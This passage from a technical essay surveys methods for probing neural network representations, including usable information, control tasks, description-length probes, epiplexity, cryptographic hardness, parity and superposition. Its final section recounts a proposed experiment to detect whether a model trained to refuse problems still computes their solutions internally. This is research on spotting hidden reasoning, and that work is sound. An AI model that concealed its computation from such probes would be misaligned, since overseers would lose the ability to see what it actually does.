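Researchers still use the measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites as an advantage that it puts many kinds of comparison on one scale, in bits. The paper also describes a version for single examples, which can be negative. Suppose one word in eight is a verb, and a probe given the word "record" assigns "verb" a probability of only 1/16. When "record" is in fact a verb, the probe's log loss is 4 bits, compared with 3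 bits for a prediction that ignores the word. The word's information about its part of speech is −1 bit in this case, even if it helps on average.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

A probe's score is hard to interpret unless we know what the same kind of probe could achieve without the representation. Baselined probing trains one probe on the representation R and another on a baseline B, such as the network's input, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the score is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates Iᵥ(R → Y) − Iᵥ(B → Y).

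Subtracting a baseline's accuracy can underrate a representation that has information the baseline lacks. Hewitt illustrates this with part-of-speech labels for the sentence "They record the record". If the baseline represents each word without its context, both occurrences of "record" have the same representation. The probe therefore labels both as nouns, the more common use, and gets three of the four words right. A second representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word, and otherwise contains only zeros. In Hewitt's illustration, a probe on this representation gets one of the four words right. Its baselined score is 25 − 75 = −50 percentage points, although it supplies exactly the information the baseline is missing.

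In conditional probing, the probe on R also receives B, while the baseline probe still receives only B. The combined probe gets all four words right, so the conditional score is 100 − 75 = 25 points. With the negative cross-entropy as the score, the method estimates conditional usable information:

Iᵥ(R → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R).

Hewitt and colleagues had to extend the original theory for this because it covered only one source of information at a time. In their version, a predictor must be able to ignore any one of its inputs while still using the others.

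In the XOR example, let B be the pair (a, b) and R the product ab. A linear probe gets 0.31 bits about Y from ab alone. When ab is 1, Y is always 0. In the other three of the four cases, Y is 1 two-thirds of the time, so on average 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain across all four. The probe gets 0 bits from the baseline B, so the baselined figure is 0.31 bits. The conditional figure is 1 bit, because a linear probe needs a, b and ab together to compute Y. The conditional mutual information is 0, since a and b already determine ab.

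Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on two language models that are now of historical interest, ELMo from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019. ELMo has an input layer that represents each word without context, followed by two layers that take context into account. With the input layer as the baseline and linear probes, they measured the following amounts of usable information, in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
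|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17-tag parts of speech, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.04 bits on the baselined figures and by 0.02 on the conditional figures, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was of information already available from the input. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers after its input layer, the baselined figures for parts of speech also fell in the later layers, while the conditional figures stayed high much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the pattern for named entities and sentiment.

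The sentiment figures for layer 1 also show roughly how large the measurement error is. In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower than the baselined one, because a probe given both B and R can ignore B. Here it is lower, at 0.17 against 0.18, so estimates from probes trained on a finite dataset can be off by about as much as some of the differences in the table.

### Memorisation, data and the size of the probe

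Usable information depends only on the best predictor in V. It doesn't account for how many examples it takes to find that predictor, or whether the predictor does most of the computation itself. Three other methods try to account for one or both.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with language. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

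On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivity was very different:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large perceptron could memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting it to ten hidden units made it much more selective and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, randomly switches off some of the numbers during training. It did not reliably improve selectivity.

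Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on layer 1 of ELMo than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that words were easier to identify from layer 1, which would help with both the real and the random tags. Later work tested this with conditional probing, which gave the probe the word's input vector for both layers. Layer 1 still led, but by less.

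Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the training tag for any word seen in training and the most common tag for any other word. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although much of knowing a language is memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found a problem with control tasks. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model itself, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it appear the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels necessarily comes from the probe alone.

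Control tasks remain in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. This inference is unreliable if selectivity can rise because words have become harder to recognise, as in ELMo's second layer.

A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. The probes predict whether copying these activations into another run will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. A control that assigns random labels to words would miss this shortcut, so the paper uses two controls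 based on position. One gives all activations from a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Against the stricter control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with averages of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are differences in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

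Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to convey the probe too.

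In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. If a weight can vary without harming the predictions, she can send a rough value, which takes few bits. The code is therefore short when a simple probe predicts the labels well.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She encodes the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, which takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per label for 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far after each block, until Bob has the full set. The message is short when a probe learns to predict well from few examples.

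With the large perceptrons that had shown low selectivity, code length separated the two tasks far more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's layer 1, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent for real tags and 91.9 per cent for random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code needed 96 and 515. Voita and Titov found these results stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy had separated the tasks clearly only after researchers tuned the probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses such probes.

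The code lengths also support Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the difference between the layers. Encoding random tags took 267 kilobits using ELMo's input layer, 470 using layer 1 and 612 using layer 2, so memorising tags for individual words became harder with depth. Encoding real tags took 163, 85 and 103 kilobits respectively. By this measure, layer 1 is the best source of parts of speech, as it is by accuracy and conditional probing, and layer 2's higher selectivity mostly reflects words being harder to recognise there.

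*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) takes a different approach to the amount of training data and revises the 2020 argument for mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell now say the earlier analysis considered only unlimited data, where pretrained representations serve no purpose. They replace mutual information with Bayesian mutual information, which is defined for an agent that starts with prior beliefs about the right probe and updates them on N labelled examples. The measure is the agent's average prediction loss without the representation minus its average loss with it. This can be negative, and with very little data BERT's long lists of activations made predictions worse because the agent overfitted.

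Pimentel and Cotterell criticise V-information because it doesn't depend on N, the number of training examples. They prove that, under technical conditions, their own measure, Bayesian mutual information, approaches V-information as N grows. Hewitt and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate, since V-information measures how well some probe in the family can do and leaves the effort of learning to be measured by methods such as description length. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) applied both linear probes and Bayesian mutual information to networks that process molecules, and found that untrained networks encoded certain properties as well as pretrained ones did.

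None of these measures ranks the gold box above the unk box, because the gold box's output is easier only for people who already know the notation. A newly initialised probe must learn from examples that "1" means true, just as it would have to learn the meaning of "blep".

Description length also puts no limit on computing time. A program that solves 3SAT by trying every assignment takes only a few lines and needs no training data. If Alice and Bob could use any program, that solver would make the labels cheap to send even when the representation is just a copy of the formula, though with 300 variables it would never finish. (Epiplexity, a newer measure, includes a limit on computing time.)

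### There is no neutral choice of family

Every meaningful measure of ease depends on a choice of what counts as easy. Usable information requires choosing the family V. Description length requires choosing a type of probe and either a prior over its weights or a training procedure. Hewitt and colleagues compare its penalty for complexity to the choice of V. Control tasks require choosing a shortcut.

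The choice of probe family can reverse a comparison between two representations. Suppose one representation is the pair (a, b) and the other is a single bit that equals a XOR b 90 per cent of the time. For linear probes, the pair has 0 bits of usable information about the XOR and the noisy bit has 0.53. For perceptrons with two hidden units, the pair has 1 bit and the noisy bit still has 0.53. Neither ranking is more correct, because the definition of usable information doesn't favour a linear family, which allows weighted sums but not products, over a family that allows both.

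The number of layers in a probe is not enough to rank probe families. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it has enough units. A limit on depth therefore restricts a probe little without a limit on width, and neither number measures difficulty in general. Xu and colleagues note that a rich family may overfit, while a very simple one may be unable to express the relationship.

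Hewitt and colleagues treat V, the family of functions, as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and they deliberately don't name a correct family. One hypothesis is that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree matches the squared distance between their representations after a linear transformation. If a small family predicts a complicated property well, the result is informative because few functions could have produced it. If the family fails, researchers have ruled out one form of encoding, but the property may still be easy to extract in another form.

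Another approach is to match the probe to the network's own components, so that the family V contains only functions a later layer could compute. This suits questions about what the network itself could do with a representation. A larger family is appropriate for someone who wants to adapt the layer to a new task, because they can attach a larger decoder.

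## What makes an answer hard to extract?

A larger probe family makes some answers easy to extract and leaves others as hard as before. Which happens depends on how much computation a decoder needs to turn one representation into an answer, and on how much data and computation it takes to find a working decoder. One requirement can be very large even when the other is very small.

### Running a decoder and finding one

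Suppose a layer only copies a hard 3SAT formula that has one solution. A decoder is easy to find, because it can simply try every assignment, but running it on 300 variables is infeasible.

Suppose a layer holds a value encrypted with the same 128-bit key for every input. Anyone with the key can decrypt the value almost instantly. Without it, the best known attacks on a good cipher are little better than trying the 2¹²⁸ possible keys one by one. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 780 times the age of the universe to try them all. Labelled examples let a researcher recognise the right key but not approach it gradually, because a key with 127 correct bits decrypts no better than a random one.

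A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of two activations, but a perceptron with two hidden units can, and it can learn to do so from a handful of examples. The XOR is therefore hard to extract only if the researcher chooses too limited a family of probes.

| What the activations hold | Running a decoder | Finding a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a hard 3SAT formula | No fast method known | Easy (try every assignment) |
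| A value encrypted under a fixed 128-bit key | Almost instant | Up to 2¹²⁸ trials |
| Two bits whose XOR is the answer | A few additions | Easy, once the family includes small perceptrons |
| The id box's number | Recover the formula, then solve it | Needs a record of every number |

A decoder for Hewitt's id box needs a lot of storage and a lot of computation, because it must keep a record of every number's formula and then solve the formula. Nobody could store this record for formulas with 300 variables, whereas a 128-bit key fits on one line of paper.

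Usable information can limit the time a predictor takes to make a prediction, but it leaves out the time needed to find the predictor. If the family V includes decryption under every possible key, an encrypted value therefore has as much usable information as the plain value. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise the measure for this omission in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

### One-way functions

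3SAT is an awkward basis for claims about a particular representation, because its conjectured hardness concerns worst cases. Cryptographers need problems that are hard almost every time, and they get them from one-way functions. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute a one-way function f. But if someone picks an n-bit x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding x or another input with the same output. "Negligible" means that, for every constant c, the chance is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

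The definition that Finzi and colleagues use allows the attacker's algorithm, for each n, a string of advice prepared in advance with unlimited effort, as long as the string's length is polynomial in n. The id box's record is far too long to count as such advice.

Multiplying large primes is a familiar candidate for an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick, but finding the two primes from 8,633 takes longer. For primes with several hundred digits, nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer.

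Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could reverse any function that is fast to compute. But P ≠ NP may not imply that one-way functions exist, since NP-complete problems could be hard only on rare inputs.

If one-way functions exist, they supply the hard formulas that the 3SAT example needs. Someone picks an input x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and writes the condition "f(x) = y" as a 3SAT formula, with extra variables for the intermediate steps of the computation. If f never gives two inputs the same output, the formula has exactly one solution. The person who picked x already knows this solution, but anyone who has only the formula must reverse f to find it.

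### Pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers can also use one-way functions to build pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that looks random to every polynomial-time test. Each test outputs 0 or 1, and its advantage, the difference between its chance of outputting 1 on a generated string and its chance on a truly random one, must be negligible. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm given the beginning of a generated string can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

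Such generators are easy to build from ciphers. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

An observer with unlimited computing power could tell a pseudorandom generator's output from a truly random string. A generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings that are a million bits long. The observer could run the generator on every seed and check whether the string appears. An observer with limited time can't complete this check, so to them the string is effectively random.

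The formal definitions describe what happens as k grows, so they don't strictly apply to a seed or key of exactly 128 bits. Cryptographers trust a particular cipher because there are too many keys to search and years of attempts to find a shortcut have failed.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

The entropy of that million-bit string is at most 128 bits, because the seed is the only source of uncertainty. To describe how the string appears to an observer with limited time, Finzi and colleagues define two quantities. They fix a time limit T and consider every program P that can do two things within it: calculate the probability of any given string, and draw random strings with those probabilities. Sending a string X with the help of P takes |P| bits for the program, plus an average of E[log₂ 1/P(X)] bits for the string itself. Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Then

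Sₜ(X) = |P*| and Hₜ(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Sₜ is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that is worth putting into the program. Hₜ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. The scheme resembles Voita and Titov's variational code, which sends both a probe and the labels, but it adds a time limit.

A string of n fair coin tosses has about n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1, with its first bit set by a coin toss, has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains patterns that take a long program to describe and that save more bits than the program contains.

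Theorem 9 of the paper deals with pseudorandom strings. Write G(Uₖ) for the generator's output on a random k-bit seed, ε(k) for the largest advantage any polynomial-time test can have, and c for a constant. Then, for polynomial time limits,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(Uₖ)) ≤ n + c,

S(G(Uₖ)) ≤ c + nε(k).

If nε(k) is tiny, the string has nearly n bits of randomness and a roughly constant amount of structure, even though a short program produced it.

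The observer can't simply use G as the program. G can draw strings quickly, but the program must also calculate the probability of a string it receives. To calculate that probability under G, the program would have to work out whether any seed produces the string.

The proof turns a good prediction into a successful test. Suppose a fast program P often gives the generated strings a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾, which saves t bits compared with sending the string as it stands. Probabilities add up to 1, so P can give this much probability to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, and a uniformly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether a string is one of them takes polynomial time, so it counts as a test, and a generated string passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε(k). Summing these bounds over t = 1, 2, ..., n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε(k) bits on average.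 The uniform program already achieves a total of n + c bits for structure and randomness. Randomness takes up nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for structure.

The result depends on a new random seed for each string, because a program could store a fixed one. Finzi and colleagues consider pairs (x, F(x)), where x is m random bits and F is a function with a fixed m-bit key that looks random to anyone without the key. A program that stores the key predicts F(x) perfectly, using about 2m bits in total, m for the key and m for x. They use such functions to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, although the proof guarantees growth only in proportion to log n, which they call very modest.

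This construction also shows that the definition counts the time a search takes only if the program carries out the search itself. A 128-bit key adds 128 bits to a program that already contains it, however long it would take anyone to find the key. The paper's experimental estimates do include training. The simplest one adds up the amounts by which a network's loss on each new training batch exceeds its final loss, and the time limit covers the computation spent on training. Encrypted data would look random by this estimate because training would not find the key.

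### How computation creates information

Time-bounded entropy, like usable information, can increase through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n bits raises it by more than n − k − nε(k) − c bits. If we ignore the small terms nε(k) and c, stretching 128 bits into a million adds about 999,872 bits of time-bounded entropy.

Computation can create structure as well as noise. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has just learned the rules plays badly. AlphaZero, a program from 2018, became a superhuman player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its network ended up with megabytes of information about chess that follows from the short rules but is hard to extract from them.

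The order in which an observer receives information also affects how hard it is to predict. Let f be a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that pairs every n-bit input with a different n-bit output. Let X be random and Y = f(X). An observer who predicts X first needs about n bits for X and almost none for Y, because Y is quick to compute from X. An observer who predicts Y first also needs about n bits for Y, but X is then still hard to predict. The paper proves that, for any constant c, predicting Y first eventually takes over c log n more bits in total as n grows. Otherwise, an attacker could draw guesses for X from the observer's probabilities and reverse f too often for it to be one-way.

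Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment with cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They trained transformers to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, using datasets of 100 million tokens.

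| Rule | New value of a cell | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quick success, with little entropy or epiplexity |
| 30 | Left neighbour XOR (cell or right neighbour) | No progress, with maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left neighbour or right neighbour) | Slow but continuing progress, with moderate entropy and high epiplexity |

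Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do almost instantly. The paper's description of the output as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation is therefore too strong for this experiment. The transformers failed to learn to produce the final row without writing out the rows in between. Since a step-by-step program can compute that row easily, the difficulty came from the type of decoder and its training.

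Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. It compared transformers that predicted the outcome of rule 54 directly with ones that wrote out intermediate rows. On small computing budgets, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more of the patterns that move and collide along the row. Beyond a certain budget, writing out the rows suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues prove their theorems for the gap between polynomial and longer running times, but they suspect that narrower gaps also matter for machine learning, such as the gap between a fixed and a variable number of steps.

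A third experiment gradually increased the difficulty of finding hidden values. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 random cells, removed the first h cells of the starting row, and trained a transformer to predict the final row from the rest. There are 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing cells. The loss settled at h bits, as expected if the network's only remaining uncertainty was about the missing cells. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This would be consistent with a network that runs all 2ʰ candidates through the rule and discards those that conflict with the cells of the final row as they appear. If so, each additional missing cell would double the work, just as each additional bit of a cryptographic key doubles the work of finding it by brute force.

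### Parity

Parity extends XOR to many bits. Given n bits and a secret subset of them, the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the subset can compute the answer with fewer than n XORs. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits, so finding the right one looks as hard as finding a cryptographic key.

With perfect labels, it isn't. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. Every labelled example then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. Take three bits and three examples:

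| Bits | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the top and bottom equations gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset contains the first and third bits. The same method, Gaussian elimination, works for 100 bits with slightly more than 100 random examples and about a million steps.

This method fails if even a few labels are wrong. Suppose a random 10 per cent of them are. Elimination works by adding equations together, and a sum of 50 labels is correct with a probability of (1 + 0.8⁵⁰)/2, or about 0.500007. A few hundred examples would still be enough to identify the subset by trying all 10³⁰ and keeping the one that agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, called learning parity with noise, and cryptographers have built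 encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists. People make mistakes when they label data, so training a probe for a parity would usually mean solving the noisy version.

Even with perfect labels, a probe may fail to learn a parity, because researchers train probes by gradient descent rather than Gaussian elimination. Suppose the label is the parity of 50 out of 100 bits, and the probe has correctly identified 49 of them. On random inputs, the parity of those 49 bits matches the label half the time, which is no better than chance. Gradient descent relies on small changes that reduce the error, and here almost none do until the probe has found all 50 bits. A parity of three bits out of 100 is much easier, since there are only 161,700 such subsets, and gradient descent can often learn parities this small.

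Extracting an answer can also take a lot of memory. Gaussian elimination for n bits stores up to n equations with n coefficients each, or 10,000 bits when n is 100. As Finzi and colleagues recount, Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many random examples to learn parity.

A perceptron with 100 hidden units can compute any parity of 100 bits, so a family of such perceptrons contains the right decoder and the usable information is 1 bit. But a probe from this family could stay at 50 per cent accuracy no matter how long it is trained. So when a multilayer probe fails, its family may well contain the right decoder, which training did not find.

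### Many features in few dimensions

Some answers are merely harder to extract with a linear probe. Many researchers think networks represent far more features than they have activations, which is called superposition. A feature here is any property of the input with a numerical value, such as whether a text is about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many activations superposition requires.

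They assume that each of m features has a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. The representation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

R = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + ... + zₘaₘ.

At most k of the values are nonzero for any one input, since a text covers only a few of the possible topics. A linear probe with weights bᵢ estimates the value of feature i as bᵢ·R, the sum of the products of matching entries. Every other active feature j adds interference to this estimate, equal to its value times bᵢ·aⱼ.

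A two-dimensional representation can store three features along directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can identify the feature and its value exactly, because the three directions lie along different lines. A linear probe can't recover the values exactly, because the three directions add up to zero, so any weights that respond to the first feature must also respond to at least one of the others. If every value lies between −1 and 1, even the best linear probe has a worst-case error of 1/3.

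A nonlinear decoder generally needs far fewer dimensions than a linear probe. Results from 2006 in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover mostly-zero data from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for m features with k active at once. The decoder finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the activations, which takes only polynomial time. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. The table evaluates these expressions for a million features with 20 active at once, using natural logarithms. It leaves out the unknown constant factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

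| Decoder | Dimensions | For k = 20, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | about 220 |
| Linear, at least | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 1,400 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | about 5,500 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples the number a linear probe needs. In both cases the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is compatible with linear probing if few features are active at once.

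The upper bound for linear probes comes from choosing directions at random, which makes any two of them nearly perpendicular. A reading stays within ε of the true value if each of the k active features interferes by less than ε/k. Random directions achieve this for all pairs at once when d is proportional to k² log m/ε².

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues put all the products bᵢ·aⱼ into an m-by-m table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d because there are only d activations. An earlier theorem implies that if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so when those k are active together,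 the error exceeds ε.

Replacing the exact reading with a yes-or-no threshold doesn't improve the lower bound, and neither does adding a constant and then applying an increasing function. These changes preserve the order of the readings, so they can't separate inputs that a weighted sum mixes up.

A feature's direction can also be very different from the weights that read it. If two features have directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), the weights b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (0, 1) read them perfectly, although neither weight vector points in the same direction as its feature. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's direction and its probe's weights can even be nearly perpendicular. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

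This is a mild obstacle compared with a one-way function. The nonlinear decoder is fast, and it becomes unnecessary if the network is given more activations. But the decoder uses the directions a₁ to aₘ, which a researcher studying a trained network must first estimate from data.

### What trained networks contain

In practice, some networks store answers in forms that linear methods miss. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store the items of a sequence at different scales, in "onion" representations. Networks can also make a nonlinear function of features available to a linear probe, as some language models do with the XOR of two features.

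Some answers also have no known fast decoder, but for a trivial reason. When a prompt contains a formula that is hard to solve, the difficulty comes from the prompt, not the network. It is less clear whether networks make information harder to recover than it was in the input. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activations alone may be an example, since Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient method for it, but nobody has shown that one is impossible.

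If a network goes on to output an answer, that answer can be only so hard to extract. The later layers turn the representation into the output, so together they are a decoder that takes modest compute to run, and anyone who has the weights already has it. An answer can lack a fast decoder only if the network never outputs it. The later layers may still compute a function far from anything a linear probe can compute.

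The evidence for answers behind a hidden key is theoretical. An engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that a layer encrypts its results. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce this, because it doesn't reward making information hard to extract, and later layers can most easily use information that can be extracted with weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The experiments of Finzi and colleagues are only indirectly relevant, because they tested what networks can learn to predict from data, not how networks encode their own activations.

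The bounds on packed features are also theoretical. They describe the best possible arrangement of directions, which training may not find. Garg and colleagues did not measure how many features a trained network has or how many are active at once. Without those numbers, nobody can use the bounds to tell whether linear probes are missing features in a particular layer.

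## If a simple probe finds the answer, did the network compute it?

When a linear probe finds the answer to a hard problem, it seems the network must have solved the problem, because a weighted sum couldn't have.

### The argument from work

In 2024, a participant in an online discussion about detecting hidden reasoning proposed an experiment on knapsack problems, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Researchers would train a language model to solve these problems and a probe to read the solutions from its activations. They would then train the model to refuse such problems and check whether the probe still worked. Another participant objected that a successful probe would show only that something in the activations correlates with the solution. The proposer replied that solving a hard problem takes computation, which the model must be doing if the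 probe isn't.

The proposer illustrated this with factoring. A model receives a large number n, the product of two primes p and q with p smaller than q, and a linear probe reads off the remainder when p is divided by 3. For 8,633 = 89 × 97, the remainder is 2. Since 8,633 itself leaves a remainder of 2, one prime must leave 1 and the other 2. But nobody knows a quick way to tell which remainder belongs to the smaller prime when n is large. Guessing would be right about half the time. If the probe were right almost every time, the model would have to be doing most of the computation needed to factor n, even if it never represented "p modulo 3" as such.

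The proposer cautioned that if a problem takes ten layers of computation, the model may perform the first nine and the probe the tenth, in which case the model hasn't quite solved the problem by itself.

We can write the argument as an inequality between running costs. Let T(network) be the cost of computing the activations from the input X, and T(probe) the cost of applying the probe. Let T*(X → Y) be the lowest cost of any method that gets from X to the answer Y with the same accuracy on the same inputs. The network followed by the probe is one such method, so

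T(network) + T(probe) ≥ T*(X → Y),

and therefore

T(network) ≥ T*(X → Y) − T(probe).

The inequality is certain, but T* is usually unknown and can be low even for a problem considered hard. The test problems may be easy. The network may have stored answers during training, so T* has to allow for methods with as much stored information as the network's weights. An easy-to-compute quantity may correlate with the answer well enough to explain the probe's accuracy. Even an untrained network does a lot of arithmetic, so a large T(network) doesn't show that the network learned anything.

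The inequality also limits what a network can do. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, far too few to factor a general 600-digit number by any published method. If a probe on such a model recovered the prime factors, the most likely explanations would be that the numbers were unusually easy to factor, that the model had memorised their factors or that the prompt revealed the answer.

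### Solutions inside a SAT-solving network

The closest real case to the 3SAT boxes is NeuroSAT, a network trained only to predict whether a formula is satisfiable (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2019, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*). Its formulas are like 3SAT formulas, but their clauses vary in length. NeuroSAT keeps a list of 128 numbers for each literal and each clause. In each iteration, it updates the clauses' lists using messages from the literals they contain, then updates the literals' lists using messages from the clauses that contain them and from their own negations. After 26 iterations, each literal produces a numerical vote, and the average vote is the network's prediction.

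The training formulas came in pairs that differed by a single negation, one satisfiable and one not, so NeuroSAT couldn't get the answer from crude statistics about a formula. On new formulas with 40 variables, it classified 85 per cent correctly, including 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones and 73 per cent of the satisfiable ones. On a typical satisfiable formula, nearly all the votes were weakly negative for several iterations, then suddenly turned strongly positive.

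After this turn, the literals' lists form two clusters. Selsam and colleagues found the two cluster centres with a standard algorithm. For each variable, they checked whether the literal was nearer the first centre and its negation nearer the second, or the reverse. This sorts the variables into two groups, one true and one false, but doesn't reveal which is which. So they tried both assignments, and for 70 per cent of the satisfiable formulas one of them was a solution.

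The unk box leaves the same two-way ambiguity, but it always solves a solvable formula, while NeuroSAT often fails. A reader can also learn the unk box's code once and reuse it, whereas the clustering has to be redone for each formula. The NeuroSAT result is more convincing because the clustering has no trained weights in which to memorise solutions.

The decoder can't have found the solutions by guessing either. Each formula has almost 200 clauses, and the chance that a random assignment satisfies all of them is typically far below one in a million. NeuroSAT's earlier iterations are also a control. The network has the whole formula from the start, yet a linear boundary can't separate the true literals from the false ones until the sudden turn. Something the network did in between made the solution easy to extract.

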